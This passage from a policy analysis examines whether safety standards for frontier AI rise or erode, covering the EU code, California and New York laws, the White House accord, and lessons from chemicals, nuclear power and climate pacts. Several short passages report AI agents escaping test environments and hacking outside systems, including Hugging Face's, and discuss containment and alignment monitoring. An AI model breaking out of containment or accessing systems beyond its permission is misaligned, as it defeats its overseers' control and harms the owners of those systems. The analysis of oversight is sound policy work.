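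Resistance from companies still mattered. They often argued that a duty went beyond the Act, which they had an obvious interest in reading narrowly. This argument worked best where the text of the Act supported it. When the text supported the duty instead, the drafters could ask for more than companies were used to doing.

### Whether the code lifted the laggards

A more favourable view is that the code turned the leading developers' practice into a standard for everyone. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued soon after the code's publication that it gave frontier developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

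The drafts clearly borrowed from the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The code's central document, the "Safety and Security Framework", is the EU's name for the kind of policy these companies had already published. The second draft suggested new risk assessments at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, the range set by OpenAI's and Anthropic's first frameworks. The four risks in the final code also closely match the four categories in OpenAI's December 2023 framework.

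OpenAI had dropped or downgraded part of that list by the time the code was final, so in this case the code preserved a practice that the company had developed and then partly abandoned. Preserving practices in this way is one thing a ratchet should do. A company's own framework cannot do it, because the company can revise the framework whenever it likes.

One indicator in the second draft would have more directly helped lagging companies catch up. It measured whether a company's framework was comparable in "rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of other companies with similar risks. The third draft omitted this indicator along with the others.

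By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta was the most notable company to refuse to sign, according to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

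The safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, so it covers fewer companies than the number of signatories suggests. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. A small developer can therefore sign the whole code without taking on any new safety work until it builds a much larger model.

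The overlap with the Seoul commitments better measures how far the code has reached lagging companies. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, nine accepted the safety chapter. All but two of these, IBM and Mistral, had already published a framework, so the code mostly attracted companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. None of the Chinese signatories at Seoul joined, nor did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

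Mistral is the best test of whether the code raised the minimum, because it published no framework after Seoul but then signed the code, which requires one from any company that has a model with systemic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral has given a framework to the AI Office, partly because later drafts weakened the duty to publish. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks. The third required them to publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and the final text has a similar condition. The code could therefore make a lagging company do more without the public knowing.

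The evidence from the other weaker developers is mixed. xAI dropped its numerical threshold for honesty in the same revision that adopted the code's vocabulary. Meta greatly expanded its framework without signing the code, so a company that refuses to sign can still do more. Meta's improvement is weak evidence that the code had an effect, because Meta may have been responding to California's law or preparing to show in its own way that it complies with the Act, which binds it even though it did not sign.

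On balance, the code made much of the leading companies' practice a common standard, and on some points it went beyond what those companies were already doing. There is much less evidence that it has improved practices at the companies that lagged behind.

### How the code could rise

The code can become stricter without anyone rewriting it, because many of its duties require "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming a particular technique. Under the second draft, a test for dangerous abilities counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators available. A benchmark on which models already achieved nearly perfect scores did not count. If one company published a much better test for biological risk, rivals that kept using an inferior test could eventually fall below the standard.

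This could spread good practices that now often appear in only one company's framework. It also gives a company a reason to hide a better method, just as Weitzman's enterprises had a reason to hold back. The second draft partly addressed this by counting methods available inside the company as well as published ones. A company therefore could not lower its own standard by hiding a method, though it could still keep the method from its rivals.

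A standard based on what others do can also fall. Under the second draft, a company had to take other published frameworks into account, but its own did not have to be "the most detailed, most thorough, or most conservative". If the leading developers all weaken their pause commitments, a company with an equally weak commitment can more easily argue that it follows the state of the art. Researchers rarely forget how to run a better test, so standards for test methods are less likely to fall in this way.

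The code can also become stricter through formal review. The AI Office and a board of representatives from EU member states must review it regularly, and the AI Office can encourage updates as technology changes or new risks appear. The third draft added that this was "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates", so a company that signed in 2025 would not automatically be bound by a stricter text in 2027. It could refuse to sign the new text and try to prove compliance in another way, as Meta must do now.

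The AI Office would still have some leverage, because companies value the code mainly as a simple way to satisfy the Commission. If the Commission stopped accepting the old text as adequate, companies that refused the new one would lose that benefit. The drafts also describe the code as a bridge to formal European standards, which could eventually replace it. Those standards could be stricter or weaker than the code, so the code's review may not decide how far the minimum rises.

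The formal review seems not to have changed the code by December 2026. In September, the Commission was still offering only the July 2025 text. The code's chairs had urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance, and the Office now chairs a Signatory Taskforce that tries to make companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could raise expectations by interpreting the existing text more strictly, but there is no public example of this yet.

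The state-of-the-art duties have applied since August 2025, but there is no publicly known case of the AI Office rejecting a framework or test for falling behind. It had little opportunity to, since the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. OpenAI's new rules for containing its research models could provide an early test case. If automatic shutdown and training without a live internet connection prove workable at OpenAI, the AI Office could treat them as part of the state of the art and ask other signatories why they do less.

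## What happens when a voluntary minimum enters law or a government accord

Law can keep a voluntary minimum from weakening by penalising companies that break their promises, and it can extend the minimum to companies that made none. But it can also limit effort, since a national law may stop states from requiring more, and a law that fines companies for missing their own targets gives them a reason to set easy ones. So far, American law has mostly required the leading developers to publish safety frameworks, as they were already doing voluntarily, while letting each company decide how strict its framework is.

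### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

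The legislature largely wrote into law what leading developers already did. It found that major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some disclosed too little. Anthropic, which backed the bill, argued that it would keep companies from quietly abandoning these practices as models became more capable or competition grew.

Companies can still abandon much of what the practices contain, provided they do it openly. A company may raise a capability threshold, test less often or delete a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the company makes the first judgement about whether it owes an explanation. Zhu's small sample shows no sign that companies explained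 their revisions more clearly after the law took effect.

Breaking a promise is riskier than withdrawing it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute over an alleged breach, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. California's Attorney General, who alone can seek a fine, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

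This kind of dispute gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A company that promises six weeks of testing breaks its framework if it stops after five, but it may not if it promised only "appropriate" testing and stopped after two days. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so it is unlikely to change much by itself. A public finding that a company broke a safety law could cost it far more. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

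An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law requires no audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

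The reporting rules in California's first AI safety law proved too narrow within a year. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI did not have to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers its narrow scope a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

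OpenAI had fought Wiener's first bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked for a stricter law, one that would make developers monitor frontier models during training and testing. OpenAI had just begun to pay for such monitoring itself, so the law would have imposed on its rivals a cost it already bore, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

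### New York's move towards California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in some respects and stronger in another before its effective date of 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

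The December text used the cost of computing to decide which developers it covered. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Hochul and the legislature's leaders agreed to replace that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue and to lower the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the core transparency duties survived largely intact, but fewer companies have to meet the additional ones. A revenue test can miss a well-funded newcomer that trains a very powerful model before it earns much revenue. Anthropic's proposed federal law would close that gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

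The amended act also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the state's law still covers the right models and companies, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York reduced its law's scope to match California's, but the new office's rules could later go further than California's law without a new statute.

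Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as more demanding than California's, and OpenAI supported both. If they are more demanding, the legal minimum has risen a little from state to state, though it started low.

### One document for the law, another for the rest

California holds a company to whichever document counts as its framework under the law, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate one for this purpose. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI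 (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The legal documents cover more risks than the voluntary ones, and the law has kept some risks on the list that the companies had chosen to remove. OpenAI's legal document includes harmful manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it. Anthropic's includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which GovAI found missing from version 3.0 of the scaling policy. California's definition of catastrophe also includes smaller disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework focuses on thousands of deaths or hundreds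 of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's scaling policy focuses on harms such as existential threats.

The voluntary documents contain stronger commitments about what a company will do if its model is too dangerous. The Governance Framework does not repeat OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, although its top cybersecurity tier describes almost the same abilities. There, OpenAI promises only to withhold a model from release while it judges that the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it "may" consult external experts. Similarly, Anthropic's conditional promises to delay are in its voluntary scaling policy.

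The voluntary documents can also be harder to change without notice. OpenAI has up to 30 days to publish and justify a material update to its Governance Framework. Anthropic must publish a new scaling policy by the day it takes effect, and its board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic keeps past scaling policies on its website, but not the withdrawn versions of its compliance framework.

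The best argument for the split is that a voluntary document lets a company make ambitious promises without risking a fine if it falls short. If everything a company published were enforceable, its lawyers would probably strike out the most demanding promises first.

But the split also lowers the legal risk of breaking those promises. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, OpenAI could argue that the disputed safeguard belongs to its Preparedness Framework, which is no longer the document California enforces. Critics could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. No court has considered either of the critics' points.

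The split has less effect on whether a company can withdraw a promise. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework. California's law would have allowed the change even if the commitment had been in the legal document. Anthropic would have had to publish a justification, but it published a long one anyway. A company less willing to explain itself would gain more from the split, because California's law doesn't require it to justify changes to a purely voluntary policy.

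### The EU's powers since August 2026

The sanctions behind the EU code are much heavier than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

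The first cases may concern the kind of incident that California's law missed. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

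It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU has much the same gap as California, because the danger arose before any release. If the Commission prevails, the legal minimum will include containing a model during tests.

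### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 addresses training directly. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
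2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president. Their companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord sets no deadline for putting the layers in place, no threshold beyond which a model is considered too dangerous, and no penalty for a company that does nothing.

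All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the two agreements can be compared directly.

| | Seoul, from May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies from several regions | Six American companies |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets thresholds and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot stay below them | None |
| Training | Assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" | Monitor abilities and alignment during training |
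| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders play | Engage an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight | Assign people and resources | Independent board committee |
| Publication | Publish a framework and report on progress | None among the four layers |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None |

The newer minimum requires more on checking and less on limits. Its third layer requires a practice that the Future of Life Institute had found to be rare. The practice resembles the audits that California removed from SB 53 before passing it, although those would have been yearly.

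However, the auditor judges whether a company's controls do what the company itself decided they should do. Suppose a company's only control against biological misuse is a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests. If the filter stops half of them, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. The Seoul text would at least have made the company set a limit on the risk.

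The accord does not cancel the Seoul promises, so a company that kept both would face a higher minimum than before. But it does not restore the pause pledges that four of the six signatories had weakened or voided. All six had already published a safety framework, so the accord also does not cover the companies furthest behind.

People at the signing disagreed about what came next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows for either view, since it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

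### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress legislates, the effect on the minimum will depend on whether states can still require more. Suppose a federal law required an outside evaluation once a year and New York required one every six months. Under floor pre-emption, New York's rule would stand. Because developers usually release the same model across the whole country, the strictest state could in effect set the minimum for everyone. Under ceiling pre-emption, no state could require more than one evaluation a year, though companies could still choose to do more.

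SB 53 has elements of both a ceiling and a floor. It overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, so Los Angeles or San Francisco cannot require more than the state does. For federal rules, it works more like a floor. California may let companies report incidents under a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks California's law. None of these provisions would apply if Congress pre-empted the state law altogether.

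In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. Even then, Anthropic said, Congress should displace only state rules on functions the federal regime had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

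The proposal also described how a government agency could act against unsafe models. The agency could intervene if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or not independent, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also intervene if the risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies ranged from fines to a ban on releasing further models. Anthropic suggested requiring the agency to go through the courts as a possible safeguard against overreach.

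On 16 October, Politico published a more modest draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

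The June proposal left several of these choices open, so not every difference is a retreat. It only suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and enforcement through the courts was one of its options. But the October draft sets a much narrower test for blocking a model. If a developer gave an outside evaluator two days for work that needed a month, the agency proposed in June could have sought to stop further releases until the developer fixed the problem. Under the October draft, the government would first have to prove that catastrophe was imminent, which is hardest to do when nobody has tested the model properly. The critics have a good case that the draft did not meet Anthropic's condition for displacing state law.

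There are good reasons to want uniform federal rules. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but still preferred federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones. A federal agency could also do work that states cannot. OpenAI observes in its Governance Framework that nobody can fully study the risk of AI-assisted nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, which no state runs. A federal minimum would still apply if California or New York repealed its law.

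Complying with different AI safety laws seems to be a modest burden so far. New York amended its law to resemble California's, and OpenAI uses a single 20-page document to satisfy California's law and to publish its summary for the EU. The burden could grow if states began to require incompatible tests, which would be a reason for a federal standard on test methods but not for a cap on how much safety a state may require.

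States have also reacted faster than Congress. After the July breach, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer protection, data privacy and other laws. These general laws applied where California's AI law did not, and a loosely worded federal ceiling could have blocked them. A ceiling would also weaken the threat of new state laws, and in Maxwell and colleagues' model that threat makes companies improve voluntarily.

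OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible protections that later become the national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing, and expects one in early 2027. Such a law could raise the minimum well above anything the states have passed. A national ceiling on state rules based only on the White House accord would instead lower the minimum. It would require outside audits, but it could also stop California from making companies publish the frameworks that outsiders use to judge them.

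## Experiments and the record of other industries

A minimum standard lets companies do more than it requires, whatever Congress decides about state law. In laboratory experiments, a low minimum often makes generous people give less, while a high one raises the average amount given. The record of chemicals, nuclear power and climate policy suggests that standards rise most reliably when somebody outside the company checks its performance and can impose serious penalties for failure. Frontier AI has only the beginnings of such outside checks and penalties.

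### What a minimum does to generous people

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a game in which an agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to a principal, who receives double the amount. The principal can first require a small minimum gift. In a version with 72 agents, the average gift was 23 units when the principal set no minimum and 17.5 when the principal imposed one. One explanation is that agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less in response.

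Kessler and Leider (2014) report in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* that several later experiments did not find a lower average, though those experiments generally found that some agents gave less. Kessler and Leider suspected that agents' reaction to a minimum depended on how it was set. They had 464 students play a similar game with a minimum of 4 units. Each pair could first make a non-binding promise that whoever became the agent would give 40. The table shows the average gifts in pairs that made this promise.

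| How the minimum comes about | Other player does not want it | Other player wants it |
|---|---|---|
| One player imposes it on the other | 29.28 | 23.62 |
| One player imposes it on whichever of them becomes the agent | 27.27 | 24.95 |
| Both players must agree to it | 19.78 | 22.22 |

A minimum that one player imposed on the other lowered the average gift by 19%. When the minimum applied equally to both players, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. When both had to agree to it, a request for the minimum raised the gift, but the largest gifts came when the pair had made the promise and the other player then left the agent free.

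The Seoul commitments are most like the version that requires consent, since each company chose to sign and the same text applies to all. A law that companies opposed would be closer to the version in which one player restricts the other. Even then, a company with shareholders and lawyers is probably less likely than a student to reduce its effort because it feels distrusted.

A minimum can also change what people expect of one another. In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) gave 309 people in the Czech Republic 1,000 crowns each (about €40) and asked how much they would spend on offsetting carbon emissions. Participants decided first without a minimum, then with minimums of 100 and 300 crowns. A lottery determined whose decisions took effect.

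In *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (2016), Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues studied a more abstract problem with 144 participants in Beijing. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.6 to each member, so contributing a token earned the group 2.4 but left the giver 0.4 worse off.

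| Experiment | Minimum, as a share of each person's money | Average gift without it | Average gift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | 10% | 344 crowns | 320 crowns |
| Abraham and colleagues | 30% | 344 crowns | 411 crowns |
| Kocher and colleagues | 10% | 7.58 tokens | 7.69 tokens |
| Kocher and colleagues | 35% | 8.44 tokens | 10.92 tokens |

The low minimum did not help in one experiment and did harm in the other, even though it forced the least generous people to give more. In Beijing, people who had chosen to give more than 2 tokens cut their average gift from 10.76 to 9.10 when 2 became compulsory. Under the minimum of 7, the average gift of people who had already given more than 7 fell only slightly, from 12.40 to 12.00.

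Some of this fall would have happened without a minimum, because people who give unusually large amounts once tend to give less the next time. The overall averages avoid this problem. If everyone in Beijing below the low minimum had moved up to it and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen to about 8.08 tokens, but it reached only 7.69. The same calculation for the high minimum gives 10.15, and the actual average was higher. So the low minimum slightly reduced what people chose to give, and the high minimum raised giving by more than it required.

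Expectations may explain part of the effect. A random draw imposed the minimum on some of the Czech participants. Those among them who had given more than 100 crowns expected the rest of their group to give about a fifth less under the low minimum, at least three times the actual fall. People who expected less from others also tended to give less themselves, although Abraham and colleagues cannot tell which caused the other. If low expectations caused people to give less, publishing what the most careful members do could prevent some of the decline. Letting groups vote on the minimum made no difference.

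For AI, this is a reason to worry about minimum standards set far below what the leading developers already do. Agreements as loose as the White House accord could lead a careful developer to expect less of its rivals, while requiring little of the laggards. But the experiments involve individuals and small sums, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect would be in an industry.

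### How a minimum changes what people consider fair

*Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, 2006) provides the best experimental support for a ratchet. The researchers divided 240 students into labour markets of six firms and eighteen workers. In every round, each firm offered a wage to the workers it had met, and each worker stated in advance the lowest wage they would accept. Half of the markets ran for fifteen rounds without a minimum wage and then fifteen with one. The other half started with the minimum wage, which was later removed.

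In the markets that started without a minimum wage, firms paid an average of 188 points. When a minimum of 220 came in, the average rose to 238, and only 7% of wages were exactly 220. Firms paid more than they had to because workers had become more demanding. A wage that had seemed generous when firms were free to pay less now seemed like the bare minimum. Before the change, only 9% of workers' demands were for 220 or more, but afterwards 49% were for more than 220.

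About half of the increase also remained after the rule ended, though only over fifteen rounds. In markets that lost their minimum, firms still paid an average of 213, compared with 188 in markets that had never had one.

An unenforced minimum also raised wages, but by less. In two further sessions, Falk and colleagues recommended a minimum wage of 220 that firms could ignore. Average wages rose from 175 to 206, about three-fifths of the rise under the compulsory minimum. Minimums also acted as norms in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, an experiment in which some participants had more money to give than others.

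Firms in the wage experiment kept to the higher standard because workers could turn them down, and a firm without workers earned nothing. In AI, large customers and skilled staff have similar power. If hospitals or banks refused to buy from a developer that had dropped its outside testing, a voluntary standard could hold without a law. The general public has much less of this power, and many of the people who objected when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause had nothing to withhold from the company.

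### When the legal limit becomes the going rate

Outside the laboratory, Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found that a limit can become the normal price. In the early 1980s, many American states capped the interest that credit card companies could charge. Well over half of the card issuers studied charged exactly the maximum, according to the 2001 working paper of the same title. Some would have charged more if the law had let them, but Knittel and Stango estimated with a statistical model that a significant share charged the maximum even though competition should have kept their rates below it.

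Suppose competition would have brought the rate down to 16% and the cap was 18%. All the issuers would earn more if they stayed above 16%, but they could not legally agree on a price. The cap gave them an obvious number to settle on without talking to one another. Keeping rates at the cap became harder by the end of the decade, as the separate state markets merged into a national one.

An interest cap and a safety minimum both limit how badly companies may treat the public, so companies could settle on a safety minimum in the same way. Microsoft's move to the EU code's yearly review schedule is a small example. But the comparison holds only where companies would otherwise compete on safety. Card issuers needed a way to avoid undercutting one another, whereas a developer whose customers don't pay for extra safety can save money by doing the minimum whatever its rivals do.

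### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Companies had to commit to the codes to belong to the association, but they assessed their own progress and faced no explicit penalties for falling short.

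American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members were improving more slowly than non-members, and that companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. This makes sense if membership improves a company's reputation and nobody checks whether the company deserves it, because the worst performers then have the most to gain.

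The finding shows that a widely adopted code can exist for years without its members outperforming nonmembers. This happened even though emissions data were public, and the association did not penalize members for poor results. The finding does not prove that joining made companies worse, since those that joined may have faced harder problems to begin with.

In the 2000s, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership. This raised the written standard. Its effect on pollution is harder to judge, because the auditors certify a company's procedures for setting goals and correcting problems rather than its emissions. A company with modest goals can pass if its paperwork is good. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

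### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators built a much stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every operator of a commercial reactor in the country has joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, which embarrasses those at the bottom.

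The operators have good reason to care about one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, they understood that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, every reactor operator in the country must also contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account, so a poor inspection can cost a company money even without an accident.

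INPO still depends on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left. Peer pressure worked much better after the company saw that the regulator was willing to act.

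Performance improved over the following decades. In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it usually had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, because regulation also became stricter and some weak plants closed. Companies also had a financial reason to improve, since running a reactor without interruptions is profitable.

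The system can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years without INPO or the regulator catching it.

### Climate pledges and a rule against going backwards

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has the most explicit ratchet of the three cases. Each country chooses its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last. Countries must report on their progress, but they face no penalty for making a weak pledge or missing it.

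Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tested a ratchet rule on 464 people in groups of four. Each person decided repeatedly how much to put into a common fund, and in some groups nobody could give less than in the previous round. People gave less under this rule than when they were free to lower their contributions. They held back at the start because a generous early contribution would commit them for the rest of the game, even if the others gave little. Weitzman predicted that factories would hold back in the same way if their targets rose with their output.

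Alt and colleagues then added a minimum. Everyone proposed one, and the lowest proposal applied to the whole group. If three people proposed 8 and the fourth proposed 3, each had to start with at least 3. Proposing 8 was therefore safe, because nobody had to give that much unless everyone proposed at least 8. Cooperation was about 25 percentage points higher with a binding minimum than under the ratchet rule alone, but a minimum that people could ignore did not help. People who had started out cooperative gave less once they saw others falling short.

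This looks inconsistent with the wage experiment, where a non-binding guideline raised wages. The results probably differ because of what people could do about a violation. Workers could refuse a low wage, which hurt only themselves and the firm that offered it. Members of a group with a common fund could respond only by giving less, which hurt everyone. AI developers are in the same position as those group members when they respond to a careless rival by relaxing their own safeguards.

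The experiment also suggests a risk in one possible remedy for the loosening that Zhu found in the safety frameworks. A law that forbade developers to weaken their published commitments would protect existing promises, but it would give companies a strong reason to promise less in the next version. A binding minimum for all developers would reduce that risk, because a company that promised more would know that its rivals had to do at least the minimum.

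Countries' actual pledges have risen, but more slowly and less evenly than the Paris rule requires. Alt and colleagues note that more than half of the updated pledges in 2021 went no further than the previous ones. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties had submitted or announced new targets for 2035, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. The report estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, compared with 2.6 to 2.8°C in the previous year's report. About 0.1°C of the drop came from changes in method, and the report projected that the American withdrawal from the agreement would cancel about another 0.1°C. Under existing policies, it projected warming of 2.8°C.

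Pledges under the Paris Agreement have improved somewhat since 2015, but they are still well short of its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United States left in January 2026, which showed that a country can escape the agreement's rules altogether. Some of the improvement is due to cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which made ambitious pledges easier to keep. Cheaper safety methods could help AI developers in the same way.

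### The conditions for a rising standard

The three cases differ in how outsiders measure performance, what happens to members that fall short, whether one member's failure harms the others, and how often anyone has to review the standard.

| | Responsible Care before certification | American nuclear power | Paris Agreement | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Public emissions data, but no outside audits | Regular inspections by peers and the regulator | National reports with expert review | Some outside reviews, often on the developer's terms |
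| Sanctions | No explicit penalties | Insurance costs, and shutdown by the regulator | None | Fines in the EU and some states, but none under the voluntary agreements |
| Shared exposure | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Climate damage, whoever causes it | Mostly reputation |
| Scheduled review | Companies' own assessments | About every two years | Every five years | Yearly under the EU code |

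Nuclear power improved most clearly, and nearly every condition was strongest there. Nobody can say how much each condition contributed, because there are only three cases and the conditions occurred together. The Paris record suggests that a schedule of reviews is not enough by itself. A review makes people reconsider a standard, but people in AI have often used reviews to loosen standards.

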